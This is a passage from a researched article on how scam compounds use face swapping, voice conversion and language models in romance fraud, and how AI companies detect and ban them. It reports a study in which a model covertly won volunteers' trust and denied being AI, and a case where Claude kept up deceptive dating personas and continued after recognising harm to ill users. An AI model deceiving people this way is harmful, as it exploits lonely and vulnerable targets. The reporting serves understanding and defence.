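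In the first test, Cox's features looked stretched across the face of Cross, who has a different build and was sitting in a dim hotel room. The sellers' support staff explained that the program replaces only the features, so the person on camera should have a similar face shape. Ian McGrew, a product manager at GetReal, was a closer match. Using public Wi-Fi at a Starbucks, he joined a Microsoft Teams call with Cox's face, raised an eyebrow and waved. He could pinch his cheek and cover his nose without distorting the image, but it warped when he spread his fingers in front of his face, and at one point his eyes seemed to bulge.

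Cox knew he was looking at a fake and was trying to make it fail. A target who has been in love for a month and is watching on a phone is much easier to fool. The results also suggest that asking a caller to touch their nose is no longer a good test. Asking them to spread their fingers is better, but even a caller who passes may be a hired model showing their real face.

Detection software may not help either. Charles Fross, who co-wrote a June 2025 study of the subject, told 404 Media that a detector called Xception was 89.1% accurate on the comparison samples but accepted almost every Haotian sample as genuine. Xception is an older image-recognition network, so the result doesn't show how well newer detectors would do.

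Haotian's makers probably used existing technology rather than inventing their own. In the program's files, Cross found several common AI libraries that detect, swap and refine faces. One was Inswapper, a face-swapping model that the company InsightFace has published for research. InsightFace told 404 Media that its licence forbids such use and that it cannot control what anonymous people do with published code.

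Customers pay mainly for the sellers' help. The sellers install the program, make the faces, send updates and open a private support chat for each buyer. Hieu gave 404 Media screenshots in which Haotian offered to install its software on site in parts of Cambodia, and a video that appears to show its staff doing so in a Phnom Penh office building. *Haotian AI*, a post on the blog Frank on Fraud, quotes an advertisement that claimed "hundreds of programmers and dozens of servers". That claim is hard to reconcile with the money investigators have traced, which would come to less than $8,000 a year each for 200 programmers.

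The program runs on the customer's computer, which limits who can interfere. OpenAI can close a scammer's ChatGPT account, but InsightFace has no account to close because anyone can download and keep its model. The seller is easier to shut down, since customers with no technical skill depend on its updates and support. Those customers would still have alternatives. 404 Media found three competing products, and Hieu's organisation said that compounds also use free programs, build their own tools and hire outside contractors.

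### The money and the missing Telegram channel

404 Media gave Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, the address of the wallet it had paid. Chainalysis found that Haotian's wallets had received more than $4 million since October 2023 and had dealt heavily with HuionePay, money-laundering services, and Chinese-language vendors that sell image editing and translation to scammers. HuionePay belongs to Huione Group, which ran a Telegram marketplace for scammers' suppliers. American authorities have cut the group off from the US financial system. Researchers cited by 404 Media say another such marketplace, Xinbi Guarantee, handled up to $21 billion in transactions.

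These payments place Haotian in the same economy as the compounds, but they do not show who used the software. Some of the money may have come from fraudsters elsewhere, or from people with no interest in fraud.

In December 2025 WIRED published an article about Haotian and asked Telegram for comment. Haotian's official channel then disappeared, which may have lost the sellers some new customers, but sales continued. The wallet that Cox paid took in more than $253,000 between 6 January 2026 and May, when he published his article. At Cox's prices, that is about 100 customers each buying a year's licence and one custom face. The sellers were still using Telegram to negotiate with buyers, demonstrate the product and provide support.

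Prosecuting the sellers would do more damage, if prosecutors could prove what the sellers knew. Erin West, a former American prosecutor who founded the anti-scam organisation Operation Shamrock, told 404 Media that a case would have to show that the seller knew its customers were scammers or deliberately ignored it. Haotian has left some evidence. While explaining how to use the program with WhatsApp, its support staff sent Cox a screenshot of a video call bearing the logo of the Washington, DC, police. The department said it had no reports of deepfake callers, although it had warned in November 2025 about people impersonating its officials on video. The security company TEHTRIS found that some of Haotian's promotional messages appeared to target romance-baiting scammers directly.

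In April 2026 Haotian announced a product that it says can defeat know-your-customer checks, in which a bank or exchange verifies a new customer, often by comparing a live selfie with an identity document. A clip with the announcement appeared to show someone passing such a check by controlling the video image of a woman. The claim comes from an advertisement, and nobody has reported an independent test. If the product works, it would help criminals open mule accounts under stolen identities, which threatens the bank that receives the money as well as the person who sends it.

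The United States has a precedent for prosecuting suppliers. The Justice Department indicted the creator of OnlyFake, a website that sold realistic AI-made images of driving licences and passports, and he pleaded guilty. His product had few honest uses, whereas face-swapping software can also be used to entertain people on livestreams.

The companies that carry the calls could also help protect victims. Zoom told 404 Media that it would add a tool in summer 2026 to warn users about synthetic sound or video. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, instead cited the tens of millions of accounts it had deleted. Microsoft, TikTok and Google made no statement. Zoom's tool would do little for romance scam victims whose scammers always call on WhatsApp.

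### Cloned voices and converted voices

Face swapping does not change the voice. If the model is a young woman who speaks the target's language, she can use her own voice. A man who has to speak as Mila needs software, and two kinds are available.

Voice cloning usually starts from text. A neural network converts recordings of a person into numbers that represent the sound of the voice, much like the identity code for a face. Someone types a sentence, and the program generates speech in that voice, including the rhythm and emphasis. This works well for voice messages but is awkward in conversation, because the other person has to wait while someone types and any laughter has to be artificial.

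Voice conversion starts from a live speaker. The program separates what the person is saying, including the timing and changes in pitch, from the qualities that make the voice recognisable. It then rebuilds the speech with another voice's qualities, a fraction of a second at a time. Hesitations, sighs and laughter remain because a real person is producing them. The two methods can overlap, since the target voice may come from recordings of a particular person.

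Voice conversion doesn't change the language being spoken, so a worker who speaks only Burmese still can't talk to a target in Germany. This helps explain why compounds pay extra for models who speak several languages.

### The Taipei ring

The most detailed case of voice conversion in a romance scam comes from Taiwan, and it did not involve a scam compound. On 2 September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a fraud that allegedly took at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 people since 2022. Focus Taiwan's *57 indicted over NT$900 million voice-cloning romance scam* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' statement. None of the published accounts mentions a guarded site or trafficked workers, but prosecutors say the alleged leaders, a married couple, treated their staff brutally, and that members who missed their targets suffered electric shocks and sexual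 violence.

The fraud also differed from romance baiting in that it used no fake trading platform. One team used women's photographs in dating profiles, and another persuaded the men who responded to help the woman meet her sales targets by buying fish oil or a power bank for NT$1,000 to NT$2,000. A third team developed the romance and asked for phones and household appliances. Women from the ring's "public relations" team went on dates with the victims, sometimes had sex with them, and collected cash and gifts. The ring then asked for more money for living expenses, medical bills or cosmetic surgery debts.

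An engineer surnamed Chung wrote software that let other members of the ring speak to victims on the phone in these women's voices. The software learned the women's voiceprints, according to a prosecutors' press release cited by Taiwan's Central News Agency in *AI變聲助愛情詐騙逾9億 北檢起訴57人最重求刑25年以上* (林, 2026). Police said Chung built it from open-source templates so that any employee, male or female, could talk to victims as the woman, according to *AI變聲詐團騙9億!* (張, 2026).

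Taipei Times' *Taipei indicts 57 over romance scam* describes the program as taking over some of the conversations, which could mean it spoke on its own. Based on the police account, it more likely converted live speech. The confusion may come from another of Chung's products. 三立新聞網's *詐團省犯案成本?* (2026) had reported in July that he was developing a chatbot that gradually replaced the human chat workers.

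Many accounts say that Chung trained the voice changer on the voices of 22 female employees, but the number seems to come from a single newspaper. Bhatia's *A Taipei Fraud Ring Trained an AI*, written for a company that sells deepfake detection, credits it to Taiwan's Liberty Times and notes that the prosecutors' website carried no press release on the case. Focus Taiwan and 林 both report the prosecutors' statement without giving a number. Tookitaki, which sells compliance software, also attributes the training on female employees' voices to prosecutors in *AI Voices, Fake Romance, Real Money Trails* (2026). The use of female employees' voices is well supported, but the figure of 22 is less so.

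Bhatia argues that nobody could expose these calls by comparing them with a genuine recording, because the women on the phone never existed. The prosecutors' account contradicts this. Victims went on dates with women from the public relations team, and the callers imitated those women. The dates probably explain why the ring copied its own employees' voices. Any young female voice would have worked for a purely online romance, but a man who had met the woman in person would notice if she sounded different on the phone.

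The police seized 67 computers containing the software. Bhatia infers that the software ran on the ring's own machines, but acknowledges that this is only an inference. If so, no AI company could have noticed the calls, just as none can notice a face swap on a compound's computer.

### How common live deepfakes are

UNODC reported in 2024 that mentions of deepfakes in online channels had risen 600%. This is the most quoted statistic on the subject, but it does not count crimes. A seller who posts the same advertisement in seven groups instead of one raises mentions by 600% without gaining a customer. The figure shows that deepfakes had become a common topic in criminal markets, but it does not measure how many victims saw one.

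UNODC also counted more than ten face-swapping tools on offer to criminal groups in the region. This is better evidence of demand, since that many sellers would be unlikely to compete without customers, but the count does not show how many copies they sold.

Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025) says that most romance-baiting call centres use Haotian for their models' video calls. As a rough check, the $4 million that Chainalysis traced to Haotian would pay for about 1,600 purchases since October 2023, at $2,496 for a year's licence and one face. That is roughly 620 licences in force at any time, or one for every 480 or so of the 300,000 people thought to work in compounds. Since one model can serve a division of 300, the claim could be true, but only if nearly every licence were in a compound and very few compounds held several. Chainalysis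 may also have missed some wallets, and prices may have changed, so the calculation can't settle whether most call centres use Haotian.

Evidence from inside the compounds suggests that workers use deepfakes regularly but to a limited extent. Di Girolamo lists deepfakes among the technologies that workers rely on, and police in Phnom Penh found image-altering software in their September 2026 raids. But insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers avoid video calls when they can. By contrast, all the insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily.

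Most of the criminal cases with named victims or defendants come from outside the compounds. Taipei Times (2025) reported nine arrests in Taiwan over deepfake video calls to Chinese women in the United States and Canada. Seven identified victims lost about $117,000 to fake energy investments. Prosecutors also indicted four members of a ring in Taichung, Taiwan, for using deepfakes to defraud at least 55 Chinese nationals of $6.3 million (Taipei Times, 2026). By October 2026, Hong Kong police had charged 14 people over a cryptocurrency fraud that used deepfakes (The Standard, *Police charge nine more in 34m deepfake crypto scam*, 2026).

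The pattern probably reflects where police can work as much as where the technology is. Officers in Taipei or Hong Kong can seize the computers when they arrest the staff, whereas operators around Myawaddy often hear of a raid beforehand.

The evidence for voice cloning in compounds is much thinner than for translation or face swapping. Investigators have taken translation programs apart, traced payments for them and interviewed a captive who used one every day. The evidence for face swapping includes job advertisements, a working copy of the software and payments tied to the compounds' suppliers. The evidence for voice cloning is mostly general statements, such as UN News (2026), which lists it alongside deepfakes among the tools of the region's criminal networks. The software is cheap enough for a ring in Taipei to have built its own, so compounds could certainly obtain it, and some probably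 have. No published case yet describes, in as much detail as the Taipei indictment, a compound worker using a cloned or converted voice on a call to a victim.

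## Could a language model do the scammer's chatting?

Most of a compound's labour goes into typing messages, and faces and voices matter only on occasional calls. A syndicate that could hand the typing to a language model would need far fewer captives and a much smaller building.

Gressel and colleagues asked insiders how far the compounds had automated their work. They also ran an experiment in which a language model and a person each spent a week trying to win a stranger's trust. They presented both parts at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic computer security conference, in August 2026.

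### What workers use ChatGPT for

All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI used ChatGPT every day, and 30 described instructions to reach it through a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. Managers forbade Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. After weeks of training, workers followed a standard routine of copying text from the chat into ChatGPT and pasting the answer back.

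Some of this was polishing, in which a worker entered a rough draft and asked for it in the style of, for example, an upper-class professional. Some was translation, into languages including Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Workers also pasted in a target's latest messages, or the whole conversation, and asked for the next reply. In that case the model already writes the message, and the worker only has to check and send it.

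Automation had not gone much further. The paper calls a practice "routine" if at least 75% of the 34 insiders (26 or more people) reported it and "emerging" if fewer than 35% (11 or fewer) did. Polishing, translating and drafting were routine, and the automation pilots were emerging. In these pilots, models wrote many variations of the "wrong number" text, managers circulated instructions that had worked well, and a single worker used a model to answer several targets at once. No insider described a model running the whole trust-building stage, the Line, without a person.

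Gressel and colleagues conclude that full automation is inevitable, partly because they saw more of the Hook and the early Line become automated over the year before they wrote. That is a strong conclusion to draw from pilots that at most 11 people described. The evidence for daily use of ChatGPT is much firmer. The 34 were not a random sample, but if many workers did without ChatGPT, at least a few of the 34 probably would have too.

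Journalists have independently found the same habit. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) profiles Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan who thought he was flying to a customer-service job in Bangkok. He says kidnappers seized him at the airport and took him over the border to KK Park, where he spent four months in a room with hundreds of other forced workers. Many of them used the free version of ChatGPT.

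Okindo targeted American estate agents, whom he found through their advertisements on property websites. He posed as an investor who had become rich from cryptocurrency, sometimes a cattle rancher from Texas and sometimes a soybean producer from Alabama. He got local expressions from ChatGPT. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or the housing market in an American town, he pasted the question into the chatbot and sent back a credible answer. OpenAI told Reuters that its model refuses requests that break its anti-fraud rules, but a question about house prices in Alabama does not break those rules.

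Okindo's bosses gave him a day-by-day script for a week-long scam and wanted at least two agents a day to pay a deposit. He approached dozens of agents a week. If he wrote to 60 and worked every day, nearly a quarter would have had to pay for him to meet the quota. Hardly any fraud succeeds that often, and ChatGPT did not make the quota reachable. The bosses beat workers who fell short and shocked them with electric batons.

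Reuters could not verify every detail of Okindo's account. HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group that helped rescue him, confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds in 2025, and his account broadly matched what about a dozen other forced workers had told Reuters. One of them, a Burmese man forced into romance scams in 2022, said that ChatGPT's release that year transformed the job because he could court dozens of targets at once with generated poems and flirtatious messages. If he remembers the date correctly, some compounds were using the chatbot well before 2024, when Gressel and colleagues found it had become the central writing tool.

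### Seven days with two strangers

In all these accounts, a person reads each message and decides what to send. To test whether a model could do this alone, Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 started the main study, of whom 10 dropped out. The remaining 22 were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, and most had degrees.

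The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer would chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, in text only, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was a language model, but the volunteers learned this only at the end. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers monitored the chats for signs of distress.

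Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the artificial partner's messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised earlier days' conversations so that the program could refer back to them. Other software supplied a character and a daily agenda, and could restart a conversation that had gone quiet. Both language models were well behind the best available by late 2026.

The human and artificial partners followed the same general plan, which the researchers took from scammers' playbooks. The artificial partner began with small talk, moved on to food, hobbies and childhood memories, and then became more personal. On the fourth day its character took a sick day to invite sympathy, and on the fifth the character mentioned helping a friend improve an app. On the seventh day both partners asked the volunteer to install an app, a harmless stand-in for the fake trading platform.

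The volunteers then rated each partner on three established trust questionnaires, with statements such as "Talking to [Partner] helped me feel less lonely." The model's average score was higher, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand if people trusted both partners equally (p = 0.007). When asked to install an app, 46% complied with the model's request and 18% with the human's.

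The model's advantage was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep promises (p = 0.076), and on trust in online conversation (p = 0.085), but these differences were not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The weaker results may matter more for the Sinker than the strong ones, because someone about to send savings to a trading platform needs to believe in the adviser as well as enjoy the company.

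The volunteers also wrote more to the model than to the human partner, sending it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called its company "almost addictive". When it forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, it could recover with a simple excuse. One volunteer asked outright whether the partner was using AI, accepted the denial, and wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The paper's separate tests of whether commercial models admit to being AI were equally discouraging.

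### Ten people against four

With 22 participants, 46% is ten people and 18% is four. The abstract reports this comparison alongside the trust scores, and the paper calls the difference significant but gives p-values only for the trust scores.

A rough test is possible because every volunteer received both requests. It depends only on the volunteers who installed one app and not the other. If the two partners were equally persuasive, each of these volunteers would be equally likely to have obeyed either one. In the most favourable case for the model, all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the model, which leaves six people who obeyed only the model. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four obeyed only the human, the probability rises to 7%, and if all four did, it is 18%. The result therefore passes the usual 5% test only if everyone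 who obeyed the human also obeyed the model.

The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app with a story about having worked on it for a friend, so the volunteer was doing a favour for someone with a stake in the answer. Some of the six extra installations may be due to the app or the story rather than to the model. A fairer test would have had the partners swap apps for half the volunteers.

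Ten of the 32 people who started did not finish, which the paper attributes to a lack of time or interest. Most targets of real scams also escape by losing interest. If none of the ten would have installed either app, the model's success rate falls from about half to 31% and the human's falls to 13%, which still leaves the model ahead.

Other features of the study probably made both partners more persuasive than a stranger would be. They introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave them the university's backing, and the volunteers had agreed to chat every day and received a small payment for finishing. The study therefore cannot show whether a model would get a reply to a "wrong number" text or keep a bored target chatting for a month. Trying a free app is also a much smaller step than wiring $20,000.

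Gressel and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They argue that real targets might do worse than their educated volunteers, who should be harder to fool. That may be true of spotting deception, but study volunteers are also unusually willing to do what researchers ask. The study's seven-day length looks less artificial given that Okindo's script also ran for a week and Koorimannil, a scam worker in the Associated Press's reporting, had four days to make a target fall in love.

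The human partners are the hardest part of the comparison to judge. They were employees with six hours of training, whereas compound staff train for weeks and practise for months under threat of violence. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. But the employees could give each volunteer at least 15 minutes a day, while a compound worker with a hundred open chats has seven to ten minutes for each. A model does not get tired, so its advantage over an overworked captive might be larger than its advantage over these employees.

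After the researchers revealed that one partner was artificial, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. If all 22 had guessed at random, 20 or more would have been right less than once in ten thousand attempts. The volunteers had noticed real differences but had no reason to act on them before the reveal. The paper attributes the result mainly to hindsight, but hindsight would not have told them which partner to name. A warning that a new friend might be software would not work as well outside the study, because judging a single stranger is harder than choosing between two partners, but it might still make some people check more closely.

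The experiment is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep up a friendly relationship for a week with people who did not expect to be talking to a model, but weak evidence that it did this better than a professional scammer. Whether it was better matters less to a syndicate, because a model that is only as good as the staff becomes attractive once it costs less than they do.

### What a chat worker costs

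Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to automating the chats, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than API access. The paper gives no figures for either. The claim is believable, though, because the syndicate would have to pay for API requests, while the captives on Okindo's floor used ChatGPT for free, copying and pasting text between two windows.

AI companies charge for API use by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the model has to process some record of the earlier conversation before each reply. A romance scam that lasts for weeks therefore uses far more tokens than a phishing email. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether models will run an online marketplace scam that asks for a delivery fee in advance, explains that the scammer pays for the tokens in every conversation, including those that earn nothing. The scheme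 is profitable only if tokens are very cheap, most conversations are with people who will pay, or the payers lose enough to cover the cost of the other conversations.

Romance-baiting scams meet the last condition easily. One victim's loss of $20,000 would cover a thousand failed conversations at $20 each. Token costs also look small next to what managers expect a worker to bring in. The Bangladeshi man's contract required him to earn $200,000 in 18 months, or about $11,000 a month. A syndicate with such expectations could afford a large API bill if it thought a model would earn as much as a worker, so doubts about quality or the trouble of building the system may have mattered as much as the price.

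Cheaper models have since weakened the cost argument. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, December 2026) compared the cost of AI agents running a romance scam with that of human labour in scam centres, using a simulated online environment. Very small models could not run the scam on their own. The most advanced models were capable enough, but their safety features stopped them. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, could run the scam without safety features stopping them, and they cut its cost by more than 90%.

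This contradicts what the insiders said, but they were talking about commercial APIs in 2024 and 2025, when the open alternatives were weaker. The comparison also depends on the cost assigned to a human worker. A syndicate may pay a trafficked worker nothing, but it still has to pay for recruiters, guards, rent, food and beds. A 90% saving leaves a wide margin for error in estimating those costs. But the figure covers the cost of running a simulated scam, and real targets might pay an agent less often than they pay a person.

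Raids make large workforces expensive, because a syndicate that loses a building also loses the staff, the computers and the bribes it has paid. But the work done by a language model can move to another country overnight. Neal Jetton, who leads Interpol's cybercrime directorate, asked why anyone would traffic people across borders and bribe officials when fewer people with AI could do the job. He was quoted in The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), a Bloomberg story from February.

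But raids also leave trained workers stranded, and bosses hire them back, which makes human labour cheaper in the short run. Syndicates will probably have the strongest incentive to automate where police keep up the pressure and help workers get home, because the syndicates then lose their supply of workers as well as their buildings.

### Automated chats in 2026

Two cases that AI companies published in 2026 show how much of the chatting criminals had already handed to AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation, very likely in Cambodia, that defrauded Indonesian men. It advertised a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis on social media, targeting men interested in luxury with keywords such as golf and yachts. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, offered a menu of women and relationships, and sent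 the men on to Telegram.

On Telegram, staff using ChatGPT worked alongside automated replies. The receptionist character introduced the men to a fake dating platform, which displayed invented announcements of other clients' prizes. A "mentor" then took over and pressed each man to complete paid "missions", such as buying a VIP card or a hotel deposit. The last and largest demand was what the scammers called the "kill". One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200. (OpenAI's report converts this to $12,000, which is ten times too much.)

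The operation divided the work as the insiders described, but automated part of it. Software handled the Hook and some of the early Line. People took the money, although the mentors also used ChatGPT to write and translate their pressure messages. The operation still had a Reception Team and a Supervisor Team, and it used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers.

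OpenAI says the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify these figures. Even if the figures are right, the chatbot may have contributed little, since OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded.

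The other case went much further in automating conversation but did not come from a compound. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps and told their mainly American users that everyone on the apps was human. About three in four profiles were characters run by Anthropic's Claude. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

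That is roughly 169,000 messages a day, automated by a single app studio. Matching that by hand would take about 200 people, each sending one message a minute for 14 hours a day. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues reconstructed was close to that size, with about 260 chat workers.

The studio's users paid in small amounts for more messages and matches, so a character only had to keep them writing, which the model did best in the seven-day experiment. A scammer also has to turn a lonely person's trust into a large transfer to a trading account, and the dating apps provide no evidence about whether a model can do that.

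The studio also used people for work that software did badly. It paid gig workers to make video calls and follow users on social media, and their real profiles appeared among the artificial ones. A weaker language model suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one. Scam compounds hire people as "models" for the same reason.

Francis, Bright and Gallacher found in *Cheap Date?* that the safety features of advanced models resisted romance scams, but Claude stayed in character in practically all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Whether a model resists probably depends largely on how much of the scam its input reveals. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few cases, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its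 reasoning but continued anyway. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

### Who would still be needed

Neither case shows a compound that has handed the weeks of trust-building in a romance-baiting scam entirely to a model. Senior specialists will probably handle the Sinker for longer, because that stage is short, the victim may resist at any moment, and one clumsy answer can waste weeks of work. The specialist also has to coordinate with whoever operates the fake platform and moves the money.

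If software took over all the chatting in the Myanmar division, about 40 of its 300 people would remain. The number of trusting targets could then grow much faster than these specialists' capacity to deal with them. The syndicate would have to train more specialists, drop the poorer targets or let software try the Sinker on victims with less to lose. It would most likely start using software this way for small sums, where a failure would cost it little.

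Jetton expects scam operations to keep needing recruiters, engineers, and people to handle the money and the mule accounts, but fewer "worker bees". In February he had not yet seen a reduction in trafficking into the centres.

Compounds also collect ransoms and release fees for the people they hold. A manager who replaced the chat workers with a model would lose that income, so some compounds may keep holding people even if a model could do their work.

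## The ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned in Poipet

One Cambodian scam operation used ChatGPT for some of the bookkeeping involved in holding workers in debt. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a coordinated network of accounts that the company had banned earlier in the year. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. It judged that the users were very likely in Cambodia and probably in or around Poipet, a city on the Thai border that news reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds.

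The network ran several frauds at once. Some users wrote as dating personas who won a target's trust and then brought up cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered fake winnings from online casinos, or posed as police officers and demanded fines for serious crimes. ChatGPT helped them invent these characters and write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram. It also produced images of passports, legal notices, share purchases and a cryptocurrency trading screen. A scammer can send an image of a trading screen as proof of somebody's profits.

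Other users did office work with ChatGPT, drafting internal announcements, translating messages between staff, and keeping records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. They also created social media ads for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals, accommodation, visas and work permits. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that these ads targeted people in India. Some conversations were about visa overstays and rewards for recruiting. Others mentioned apparent detention, attempts to escape, and whether trafficked people could be prosecuted for scams they had been forced to commit.

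OpenAI could not establish how much money the network took. The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars. Hundreds is a small number for a compound, since Koorimannil alone kept up more than 100 chats at a time. Either the network was small or most of its conversations did not go through ChatGPT.

### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI sorts what scammers write into the ping (first contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). It introduced these terms in *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), which is about a Cambodian group that offered people absurdly high pay for liking social media posts and then charged them deposits and "handling fees".

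The ping corresponds to the Hook and the sting to the Sinker, but the zing differs from the Line. The zing is an effect on the target and need not take weeks, so a fake police officer can ping and zing someone with a single text, without befriending them first. OpenAI's terms therefore suit a network like the one in Poipet, which used both romance and threats. Hook, Line and Sinker describe romance baiting better because they also mark the point where a chat worker hands the target to a specialist.

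In Poipet, the zing included romantic language, "risk-free" investments, instructions to keep the conversation secret, and bonuses about to expire. For the sting, the scammers asked for deposits, activation fees or fines, then for a screenshot of the transfer.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI saw details about the people behind the persona that a victim's bank would not, including what they owed their employer, but it did not see the payment itself. Victims send screenshots of their transfers to the scammer, and OpenAI sees one only if the scammer uploads it.

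Scammers who use a chatbot as an office assistant reveal a lot to it. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a centre, very likely in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to organise schedules, manage its accounts and assign desks and dormitory places. Some of its staff asked what penalties people face for online scams. OpenAI reported that users in the Klub Romantis case gave their occupation as "scammer" when seeking tax advice. They also had ChatGPT produce daily reports that identified each victim, the staff assigned to the case, and the amount planned for the "kill". If those names were real, OpenAI had a list of people about to lose money, which their banks would have found very useful. OpenAI's account of the case does not mention any attempt to warn them.

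Another Cambodian operation invited people to WhatsApp investment groups, where an "expert" talked with several investors of varying confidence. To a newcomer, they looked like half a dozen strangers in conversation. OpenAI could see that one user was supplying every speaker's lines, because the scammers had translated the whole exchange from Chinese in a single block.

In other cases, OpenAI sees only parts of the conversation. The "Wrong Number" scammers did not use ChatGPT for the routine greetings they could send to everyone on WhatsApp and Telegram. They mostly used it to translate targets' messages into Chinese and their own replies from Chinese. In the romance-baiting case of February 2025, OpenAI saw some targets call out the scam or tell the scammer to leave them alone. Other chats mentioned transactions worth thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had paid.

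### Where the leads came from

An earlier tip from Meta, which owns WhatsApp, started the investigation in OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), about Cambodian scammers who offered Urdu speakers paid work writing fake reviews. In the "Wrong Number" case, the scammers texted a batch of apparently random British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The group behind the fake investment chats later made the same mistake. Anthropic (2025) followed a lead from an independent researcher to a Telegram bot for romance scammers. The bot advertised Claude as a "high EQ model" and had more than 10,000 users a month, but Anthropic did not link it to a compound.

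These companies need one another's leads because WhatsApp can see that an account is messaging hundreds of strangers but can't read the messages, while OpenAI can read a user's requests but usually can't see where the answers go. A phone number or internet address found at both companies could link a WhatsApp account to a ChatGPT user, although OpenAI has not said what WhatsApp gave it. OpenAI also passed signals from the Poipet network to other companies and the authorities.

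Meta has also worked directly with police. A pilot in December 2025 removed 59,000 accounts, pages and groups. During a joint operation in Bangkok in March 2026, Meta disabled more than 150,000 accounts using information from law enforcement, and Thai police arrested 21 people (Meta, 2026). Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) describes a third operation, which included other technology companies and led to more than 60 arrests. According to Fox News, Meta removed 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups in that operation, Microsoft disabled about 20,000 accounts, and Starlink cut off thousands of internet terminals.

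| Published | Company and operation | Lead or evidence from outside | Accounts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI: romance baiting, Cambodia | Meta had found related activity | A "cluster" |
| February 2025 | OpenAI: fake review jobs, Cambodia | Tip from Meta | A "cluster" |
| June 2025 | OpenAI: "Wrong Number", Cambodia | Text to an OpenAI investigator | No figure |
| August 2025 | Anthropic: Telegram bot for romance scammers | Independent researcher | No figure |
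| October 2025 | OpenAI: fake investment groups, Cambodia | Text to an OpenAI investigator | No figure |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: Klub Romantis, Cambodia | None named | A "cluster" and one API customer |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: fake law firms, Cambodia | None named | A "cluster" |
| March 2026 | Meta: scam centres across the region | Police information | Over 150,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: Poipet | Lead from WhatsApp | No figure |
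| September 2026 | Anthropic: dating apps run from China | None named | No figure |

The fake law firms ran a "recovery agent" fraud, using ChatGPT to make lawyers' membership cards and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere.

Google's record is harder to compare because the company went to court. *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* (Schneier, 2026) describes its lawsuit against Outsider Enterprise, a group that offered nearly 300 scam templates. The group reportedly used Telegram channels to teach customers how to copy government and company websites with Gemini. Google also worked with American phone companies to block the group's texts. The case concerns fake websites and text messages and does not involve a compound.

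### What a ban achieves

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether the people behind any operation in the table later came back. OpenAI says scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption, changing some of their habits to avoid detection. Some Cambodian scammers told ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. When WhatsApp closed the fake investment groups, the operators generated messages blaming the closures on a competitor's false reports.

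Losing a ChatGPT account disrupts a scam less than losing a WhatsApp account, which can cut the scammer off from the target. The target doesn't know about the ChatGPT account, and the scammer can open another or switch to a different model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company increasingly finds groups using several models.

Anthropic's bans outside fraud have had mixed results. In May 2026 it banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned two of four accounts that a North Korean hacking group had just created, the group abandoned the other two, though it may have opened new ones elsewhere. A scam centre with hundreds of workers and daily quotas has more reason to return than to give up.

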